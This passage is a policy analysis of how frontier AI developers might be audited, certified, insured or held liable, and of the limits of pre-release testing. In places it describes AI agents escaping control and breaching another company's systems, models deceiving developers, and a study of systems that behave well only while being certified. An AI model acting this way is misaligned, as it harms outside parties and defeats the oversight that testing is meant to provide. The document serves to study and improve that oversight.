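The summary also targets California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois law as very similar to these two, with the prominent exception of its audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York rely on the developer's own documents. California's law passed in 2025, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

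*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to learn. Governments that act too soon may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. States get information quickly, without waiting for enough competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues reply that many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publication alone cannot settle whether a company is safe.

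California has started to prepare for auditors but does not require audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether developers of the most powerful systems must accept evaluators inside the company and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how to license auditors. Illinois, by contrast, has set a firm date for the first audits but gives only a general instruction to follow accepted auditing standards.

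### Promises from the companies

Some developers have agreed to outside scrutiny before any law requires it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without penalty, though it would risk embarrassment.

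Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company over a long period, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. In principle, this is closer to continuous auditing than a yearly visit. An embedded evaluator can see a safety decision while it is still being made, instead of reconstructing it from minutes written months later.

The value of these audits depends on their terms. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for this work, Jefferson Public Radio reported. They asked each company to admit several groups of evaluators, give them full editorial control over what they publish, and grant them the same access as its own safety staff.

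OpenAI met the last of these requests in November, when it named its four groups of assessors. It promised them technical access well beyond AAL-1, but their access to people and records may fall short of the higher levels. AAL-2 calls for interviews across several departments, and AAL-3 for continuous access to messages about safety. If Sydney Von Arx's objections to the arrangement are right, the assessors may learn a lot about OpenAI's models but much less about how its managers decide what to do with them.

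### What happens between audits

One objection to a yearly audit is that AI companies do not work to a yearly timetable. If an auditor in Illinois finished its work in February 2028, the company could release a new model in March, then replace it in August and again in December, all before the next audit began. The engrossed text also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the findings might describe practices the company had already abandoned.

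This objection is strongest against audits of models. A company's security habits and lines of authority change more slowly than its models do, so if it followed its own release procedure in February, that is some evidence that it also did so for the model it releases in March. The evidence is weaker if a competitor has launched a better product since then and managers are in a hurry.

Illinois partly fills the gap between audits with reporting requirements. A developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the developer writes all of these reports itself, and nobody outside the company has to check them before the next audit.

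Supporters of repeated auditing would therefore allow events, as well as a regular schedule, to trigger an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident or a substantial change to a model. If an IVO decided that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to report this. These measures would not satisfy those who want someone to approve every model before release.

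How well a trigger works depends on how it is defined. The federal bill counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas the Illinois text counts it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped control and broke into another company's computers, without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, that would be an incident under the federal bill. Under the Illinois text, it would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

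An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a company that releases models every few months could trigger a second audit before the first is finished. Auditors could avoid this by staying at the company and updating their conclusions after each change, which is roughly what AAL-3 would involve. Until that is feasible, they will have to choose between auditing every release quickly and auditing only a few thoroughly.

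## The case for voluntary certification in exchange for legal protection

Approval before release and compulsory audits both need a government willing to force developers to comply. Supporters of voluntary certification would offer developers incentives instead. The government would decide which harms developers should prevent, and licensed private bodies would compete to check whether they do. A developer that passes would get some protection from lawsuits and a seal to show its customers. One that dislikes the terms could decline certification and face lawsuits without that protection.

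Supporters expect private bodies to attract engineers governments cannot afford and to update their methods faster than legislatures can amend laws. But the idea began as a plan for compulsory regulation.

### From regulatory markets to voluntary certificates

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments make AI companies buy regulation from private firms. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI governance, both had ties to OpenAI at the time. In one of their examples, a government sets a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator might search data from the cars for risky behaviour, or develop technology to change the cars' software directly. Each carmaker must choose a regulator but may switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. A regulator whose customers have too many accidents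 risks losing its licence.

Clark and Hadfield did not want regulation to be entirely voluntary, because that would leave too much power with companies that profit from AI. They also saw that the market for regulators might be too small. If only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators, and frontier AI is close to that situation.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Dean Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. A certificate would cover the company rather than a single model, because companies update their models almost weekly.

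In return, a certified company would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for wrongful harm) when a customer misused its model. If a fraudster used the model to steal people's savings, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the company. The company would still be liable for its own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. The immunity would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI after its agents breached Hugging Face.

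In Fathom's IVO model, the government sets the outcomes and companies choose whether to participate. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies would opt in to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". Each legislature would have to decide what legal clarity means. The FRONTIER Act also uses IVOs, but would require the largest developers to participate.

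| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | Fathom's IVO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Government sets outcomes; private regulators choose the methods | Licensed private bodies | Government sets outcomes; IVOs write technical criteria |
| When the certificate is issued | No single certificate; the company signs a contract with a regulator | When the company meets the private body's standard | When a product passes verification |
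| How often it is renewed | Continuous oversight | Yearly audit | Depends on the law |
| What ends it | The regulator loses its licence, or the company switches | The company breaks the standard, or the private body loses its licence | Depends on the law |
| What the developer receives | A way to meet a legal duty | Immunity from tort claims over customers' misuse | A seal, and a legal benefit that depends on the law |

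### Protection granted before the harm is known

The date of a certificate matters more here because the certificate can decide a lawsuit over an event that has not happened yet. Suppose a private body certifies a developer in January. In June, a criminal uses the developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers. Investigators find that a cheap filter, which a competitor already used, would have blocked the request.

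In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital could argue that a reasonable developer would have installed the filter. Under Ball's full safe harbour, the hospital could recover from the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would be true even if the certifier had forgotten to ask about filters.

Ball replies that courts are badly suited to writing safety rules. Juries have no expertise in AI and award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the compensation paid in tort cases reaches the victims. Lawyers also have a reason to sue whoever has the most money. For example, Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. Ball expects that someone harmed through such a product would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

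He also compares AI developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of telephone fraud. But a developer has far more control over what its product helps people do. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as making a model resistant to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests. He would rely on certifiers to require such safeguards in advance. A court has the advantage of knowing which safeguard was missing, although hindsight can make an unlikely accident look easy to foresee.

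### Ways to limit the protection

Ball suggests several weaker versions of the safe harbour. One is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The hospital could then present its evidence about the filter. But people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would help developers only if the law demanded stronger proof than usual. Ball thinks the presumption might not be enough to persuade some developers to join.

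Another option is to exclude the largest harms. Ball suggests that immunity might apply only to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or with fewer than a set number of deaths. Above that limit, the developer would have either a presumption in its favour or no protection. A neutral party named in the law would estimate the damage so that a court could tell which rule applied. Victims of a catastrophe could sue, but the developer might not have enough money to pay them, which is one reason others propose compulsory insurance.

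A developer could also lose its protection by breaking the standard. If a certifier was negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball wants this threat to keep developers away from lenient certifiers, since one customer's disaster could expose all the others to lawsuits. He admits that the penalty is indiscriminate. Officials might hesitate to use it if several careful companies would suffer too.

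Ball does not specify whether revocation would affect claims over harm that occurred before it. If it applied only to later harm, the hospital still could not sue, even though the attack on it had exposed the problem. If it also applied to earlier harm, developers could not count on the protection when deciding whether to join. A legislature could compromise by ending protection as of the day the developer first broke the standard. That would help the hospital if the developer had switched off a required filter, but not if the standard did not cover filters.

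### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's lawmakers chose a much weaker benefit than Ball's. Reports give two bill numbers for their pilot programme, and both are correct. The legislature first put the pilot in section 33 of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became Public Act 26-15. It then replaced that section with section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute House Bill No. 5222* (2026), which became Public Act 26-100. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the replacement as "substantially similar".

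Reports also differ on how much protection developers would get, partly because the bill changed. An earlier version of SB 5 contained a "safe harbor program" that would have given AI users some protection from state privacy and unfair-trade laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom more accurately describes the benefit that passed as "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits.

Under SB 5 as passed, a developer sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model may show the court its certificate if the certificate covers that type of harm. The bill does not require the court to presume that a certified developer was careful. The developer cannot use the certificate in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

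So a jury could see the certificate and still find the developer careless. This largely avoids the problem of deciding too early, because the court hears all the evidence once the harm has happened. But it may not reward developers much, since courts often let companies show they followed recognised standards even without a special law.

SB 5 allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant must propose which risks it will check, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure the results. The department then agrees on the scope and minimum standards with each one. In Fathom's description of the model, the state sets the safety goals, but under SB 5 the certifier drafts them and the state approves them. Two IVOs could therefore tolerate different amounts of the same risk.

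The certificate covers a model rather than a company and has no fixed expiry date. Each IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting where people use it. The state can remove an IVO from the pilot if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The text does not specify what would then happen to the IVO's other certificates.

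Under SB 5, the pilot runs for three years, from July 2027 to June 2030, though Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes it as lasting four. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, including how many companies took part. Few lawsuits over verified models are likely to have reached a verdict by then, so the evaluators will probably know little about how much a certificate helps in court.

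### California's two laws

Fathom was the official source of California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill initially offered developers a stronger reward. Under the 2025 version, developers of certified models would have had a legal presumption in their favour in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The attorney general would have appointed the private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, as BillTrack50's *CA SB813* explains.

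Lawmakers then rewrote the bill around a new state commission. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The version that became law on 9 September 2026 gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework with requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence. The office does not list protection from lawsuits among the law's provisions. It also calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the nation, although Connecticut's legislature had passed its pilot in May.

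CIO Dive reported that AB 1405's register of auditors comes with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The register is compulsory, unlike the framework in SB 813.

California is preparing a supply of qualified certifiers before giving developers a legal reason to hire them. Connecticut offers a modest legal reason from the start. California's approach makes courts less likely to give weight to a certificate from an incompetent body, but its certifiers may wait a long time for customers.

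### Whether developers would join

A developer will join if it expects the extra sales and lower legal costs to outweigh the cost of certification. The fee alone should not deter a large company. If a certificate reduced the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by one percentage point, that alone would be worth $500,000, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a limited audit costs. Delays and the exposure of secrets could cost more than the fee.

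A certificate may also be worth little to customers. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the market does not reward trustworthy AI because buyers cannot tell careful developers from those with good marketing. Publishing more information does not solve this, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to opposing lawyers and competitors, while a company that says little avoids that risk. The records of a certification audit could create the same problem if a court ordered the developer to hand them over.

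Papakonstantinou and colleagues think independent certification would let buyers recognise and reward the better developers. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. This suggests that some investors would welcome a certificate they could trust. The survey is much weaker evidence that customers would pay more for a certified model or choose it over a better uncertified one. Customers have even less reason to care about certification when the harm would fall on other people.

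Supporters reply that a few large buyers could create the demand. Ball expects a certificate to matter most to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, where a supplier's reputation is very important. Clark and Hadfield describe how, after the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, American clothing retailers wrote safety standards into their supplier contracts and arranged inspections, while European retailers also accepted outside arbitration. Governments can similarly make private standards a condition of public contracts. But the retailers acted after a disaster, and they could choose among many factories. A bank that wants one of the best AI models has only a few suppliers, and it can't insist on a certificate if none of them has one.

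Legal protection could attract developers even if no customer cared about the seal. But a developer that expects many lawsuits has the most to gain from immunity, so a generous safe harbour could appeal most to the companies whose products do the most harm. A modest benefit like Connecticut's is less likely to have this effect, but it may attract hardly anyone. If few companies join the pilot, its evaluators will have to work out whether the legal benefit was too small, customers did not care, or developers were unwilling to let outsiders audit them.

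## The case for judging developers after release, through courts and insurers

Courts judge a developer after harm has happened, so they can use that harm as evidence. Supporters of this approach would let a company release a model when it chose, then hold it responsible for the results. Depp opposes licensing because tests cannot anticipate every use of a model, and would hold responsible whoever controlled the cause of an accident. A developer that misrepresented its test results would usually be responsible, but a hospital might be if it used the model outside its stated conditions.

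Lawsuits change what companies make. Depp cites a 2026 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that medical-device firms introduced fewer products while defending product-liability suits, but that the slowdown was temporary and the suits prompted safer devices. The injuries in these suits were common enough to reach court, so the study is weaker evidence about disasters that might happen once or never.

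A lawsuit also comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it. Supporters therefore want private parties with money at stake, mainly insurers, to decide what checks developers need.

### How liability leads to inspection

A developer that expects lawsuits can buy liability insurance. The insurer pays claims up to a limit and charges a premium based on how likely and how large it expects them to be. Suppose it covers $1 billion of damage and puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year. It must charge at least $20 million a year to break even on average. If an audit leads the developer to fix a weakness and the chance falls to 1%, the insurer can charge $10 million less. The developer then saves money if the fix costs less than that.

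According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), insurers can refuse to cover a company that does not meet a safety standard, inspect or monitor it during the policy, and refuse to pay if it breaks the terms. Commercial liability policies normally last a year, so the insurer can reassess the company at each renewal.

Liability for harm after release can thus lead to a check before release, because a developer that wants cover in place by then must first satisfy an insurer. If the law makes cover compulsory, an insurer's refusal has much the same effect as a regulator's refusal of a licence. The main difference is that an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims.

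Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that does not pay for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers do little to punish a developer for them. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he did the research before he joined.

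### Boilers and computer security

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check products from cars to medical devices.

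A qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler. Auditors of frontier models have no settled list of faults to look for, so they cannot count on spotting one.

Computer security is a closer but less encouraging comparison. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a think-tank paper sponsored by Fathom, summarises a critical study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

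Trout adds that some insurers sent lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. An insurer can reduce its payouts by hiding the cause of an accident as well as by preventing the next one. More recently, cyber insurers have started scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

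### Compulsory insurance in place of hired certifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, offers the fullest proposal for using insurers to check AI developers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that frontier developers should have to carry liability insurance. Insurers would take on the role that other proposals give to IVOs. He expects IVOs to be lenient because developers would choose and pay them.

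His model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Nearly every state requires car owners to insure against harm to other people, so insurers pay when a driver hits a pedestrian. They want to know which cars are good at avoiding pedestrians, so the IIHS tests for that.

Weil contrasts this with Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. He thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand honest testing. A company hacked by someone else's AI agent did not buy the agent, so it had no way to demand honest testing.

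The comparison with the IIHS is weaker in two respects. Car insurers handle huge numbers of similar claims, so they can check whether a rating predicts accidents. They also insure drivers, so a carmaker with a bad rating cannot punish them by taking its business elsewhere. A frontier developer would be a very large customer of its insurer. Weil replies that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. But if serious claims are rare, a careless insurer could make a profit for years before that happened.

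Under Weil's plan, each policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year. A new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, or the discovery of unexpected abilities would prompt a new assessment, but ordinary updates would not. The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an outside firm to do the evaluation. The developer would keep its full legal liability and bear part of each loss, so it would still have a reason to be careful.

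The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. As Weil says, officials would not have to judge which models are safe, but to choose a sensible minimum they would need some idea of how much damage a frontier model could do.

### The insurance market in late 2026

More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, according to the broker Aon, as reported in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times. Insurers have not priced this "silent" risk and are unlikely to have inspected anything before taking it on.

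Many insurers are preparing to stop covering generative AI. In January 2026, standard wording became available for excluding it from general liability policies. The broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators approve more than 80% of these requests, Allen reports.

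Insurers are retreating less than their filings suggest, because an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG, for example, told the Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Insurers also face resistance from Marsh, the largest insurance broker, which told them in October that it would advise clients to avoid any insurer that imposed AI exclusions.

Allen reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, nine have limited cover and 90 are excluded. Companies can still generally insure against physical injury from a defective AI product, a privacy breach, or a discrimination claim over a hiring tool. They have far fewer options for most other kinds of loss.

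Specialist insurers fill some of the gaps, but on a small scale. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports. AIUC also covers up to $50 million, but only for companies certified under its own standard for AI agents, which requires third-party tests every quarter. Other insurers often simulate how a system will perform before they price a policy, a step the Journal calls a "de facto audit".

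These audits examine particular products more than the companies behind frontier models. Munich Re, for instance, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most frontier models. There is little sign so far that insurers can obtain the records, interviews and internal access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

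Frontier developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as Weil's plan would require. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

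OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it adds no independent inspector, so Trout would not let a developer use its own captive to meet an insurance requirement.

### Damage larger than the developer's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut the annual chance of this by one percentage point. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage a year, but it would save the owners only $500 million, because they can lose no more than $50 billion. They would therefore have no financial reason to pay for it.

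Compulsory insurance helps because the insurer also has money to lose. If the developer had $100 billion of cover and its premium accurately reflected the risk, the safeguard would save it a further $1 billion a year. That saving would still not be enough to justify the safeguard, even though the cover would be more than 300 times what OpenAI reportedly had.

The gap could be much wider in practice. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, roughly a thousand times as much, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost more. He accepts that premiums would not reflect disasters on this scale, because such disasters would bankrupt the insurer too.

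One reply is to make developers share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator carries insurance, and all of them contribute if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that operator's coverage. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several large insurance companies, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would back both. Each developer would then have a reason to care how carefully its competitors behaved.

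Copying the nuclear system for AI would be difficult. The country has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known locations. Allen points out that a defect in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, so the law would have to define which failures counted and who could declare one.

Trout would prefer developers to insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual could fund safety research that benefits all its members, and they could put pressure on a reckless competitor. If developers did not form one voluntarily, he thinks the government could require cover for catastrophes and make insurers offer it jointly.

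Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that might have happened. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends wider use of punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Awarding damages after a near miss would let courts act while the developer could still pay, but a judge would have to estimate the size and likelihood of a disaster that didn't happen.

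Finally, Weil argues that better security, closer monitoring of agents, and other precautions that prevent ordinary insurance claims also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for a model that escapes from a test, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a filter that blocks dangerous laboratory advice might never prevent an ordinary claim.

### Harm whose cause nobody can prove

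A court can make a developer pay only if the victim can prove the case. According to Ada Lovelace Institute research that Allen cites, British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person normally has to show that the developer was negligent. That is hard when the industry has no settled standard of care. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

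Trout proposes no-fault liability for certain catastrophes, meaning the developer would pay even if it had been careful. He points to American laws from the 1910s that made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, although better machinery also contributed. Depp objects that broad no-fault liability would make developers pay for risks they did not control, such as a customer's careless security settings.

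No-fault liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to show that the model caused the harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help plan an attack, investigators might never find the conversation. Even when the cause is known, the developer may hold most of the evidence. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what its agents had done during the breach, and by early September OpenAI had not agreed.

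Allen proposes better incident reporting as a remedy. Companies could report routine failures to an anonymous database, modelled on the one that collects near misses from pilots, and would have to disclose severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. This would help courts and insurers when a company knows what went wrong, but much less when people download a model and run it themselves, because the developer may have no record of how they used it.

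### Risks with no loss history

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but frontier AI has produced few, and their sizes vary enormously. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over false information from its chatbot, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Nobody has yet valued a claim for an AI-assisted pandemic. Even a longer record of claims might not reliably predict losses from next year's models.

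Weil replies that an insurer can set a price at which it will take the risk without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, and can charge more when there is little evidence. It could base that price on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely people use the model. Developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to examine.

Trout adds that testing a live AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. He also notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operated. That was roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had put the chance at one in 20,000. But the insurers were not carrying the risk of a nuclear disaster alone. Private companies had refused to do so, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act.

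Insurers also need access to a model to price its risk. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that limited access to models such as Mythos, and public tests that had become too easy, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Until insurers have more claims to study, they will have to rely heavily on tests that Depp considers inadequate for deciding whether a model is safe, though they will lose money if they trust those tests too much.

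## What can be known about safety before release

Anyone who certifies a model before release has to use its behavior with a few testers to predict how it will behave with millions of people. Supporters of early certification think a good examiner can do this well enough to stop the worst models. Those who would rather wait think such predictions are too unreliable.

### What a clean test record can prove

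A model that passes all n of an examiner's tests may still fail occasionally. If the chance of failure on each use is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of showing up in the tests.

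After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. If people use the model 10 million times a day, the examiner cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but ruling out more than one a day would take 30 million clean tests. A model that failed once in 10,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day, would have about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

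A model's failures matter little if it gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, but a great deal if it helps a terrorist. For the worst harms, examiners try to avoid having to estimate how often safeguards will fail by testing whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. A model that cannot design a pathogen even with its safeguards switched off will not do so for any user. Once a model has the ability, though, the examiner has to make that estimate.

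The assumptions behind the bound also fail in practice. Test questions written by one team share that team's blind spots, so 3,000 of them may provide much less information than 3,000 independent tests. Some users try to make the model fail, and one who finds a way can share it with thousands. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

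Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, as aviation regulators do. A critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. This is one reason aviation also relies on strict rules for how engineers develop software.

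The statistical method Levy and Perl recommend measures how close a model comes to an error each time someone slightly alters an input. It needs far fewer tests because it also assumes that these measurements follow a bell curve, which it uses to estimate how often the model would make an error. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. However, the bell curve does not fit every kind of model, and the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks. The method therefore suits an automatic braking system, their main example, better than a chatbot that criminals will try to misuse.

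### Attackers who wait for the certificate

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who can tamper with the information an AI system receives, but waits to do so until the examiner has issued a certificate. During the tests, the system behaves exactly as it would with no attacker, so no test can detect the attacker. Some carmakers used a similar trick with software that kept emissions low only during official tests.

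Singh proves that such an attacker can cause at least H(v − p)(1 − γ) additional failures on average. H is the number of unchecked uses of the system after certification, v is the failure rate under attack, p is the ordinary failure rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the examiner certifies a system nobody is attacking. With 40 unchecked uses, a failure rate of 90% under attack and 22.5% otherwise, and a 95% chance of certification, the attacker can cause about 26 additional failures.

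The formula does not include the date of the certificate or the number of tests, so a later date or a stricter test leaves the result unchanged, provided the examiner still certifies good systems equally often. Shortening the period without checks or limiting what an attacker can do afterwards does help.

Singh tested this in simulations. Robots working together came too close to each other in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. An AI banking assistant committed about two additional security violations for every four tasks. In another experiment, an AI model played the attacker and used unreliable clues to estimate the probability that certification had happened. Its estimates averaged 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

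Continued monitoring of a banking assistant, with the power to revoke its certificate, cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, although the assistant also completed fewer tasks. The assistant was an old, small model, so the figures may not carry over to frontier systems. The mathematical argument for revocable certificates over a single decision at release does not depend on these figures.

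### Days or weeks with a model

Evaluators of frontier models have much less time than these calculations require. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the test periods that developers and evaluators had published. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of its results. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

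| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
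| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. In the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to that. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks for testing. The published figures do not show a steady decline, but many developers never disclose how long outside testers had, so the table may not be representative.

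Evaluators also differ in how much access they get. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI let some outsiders test versions of GPT-5 with the safety filters off and without training to refuse harmful requests. Others told Axios they had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

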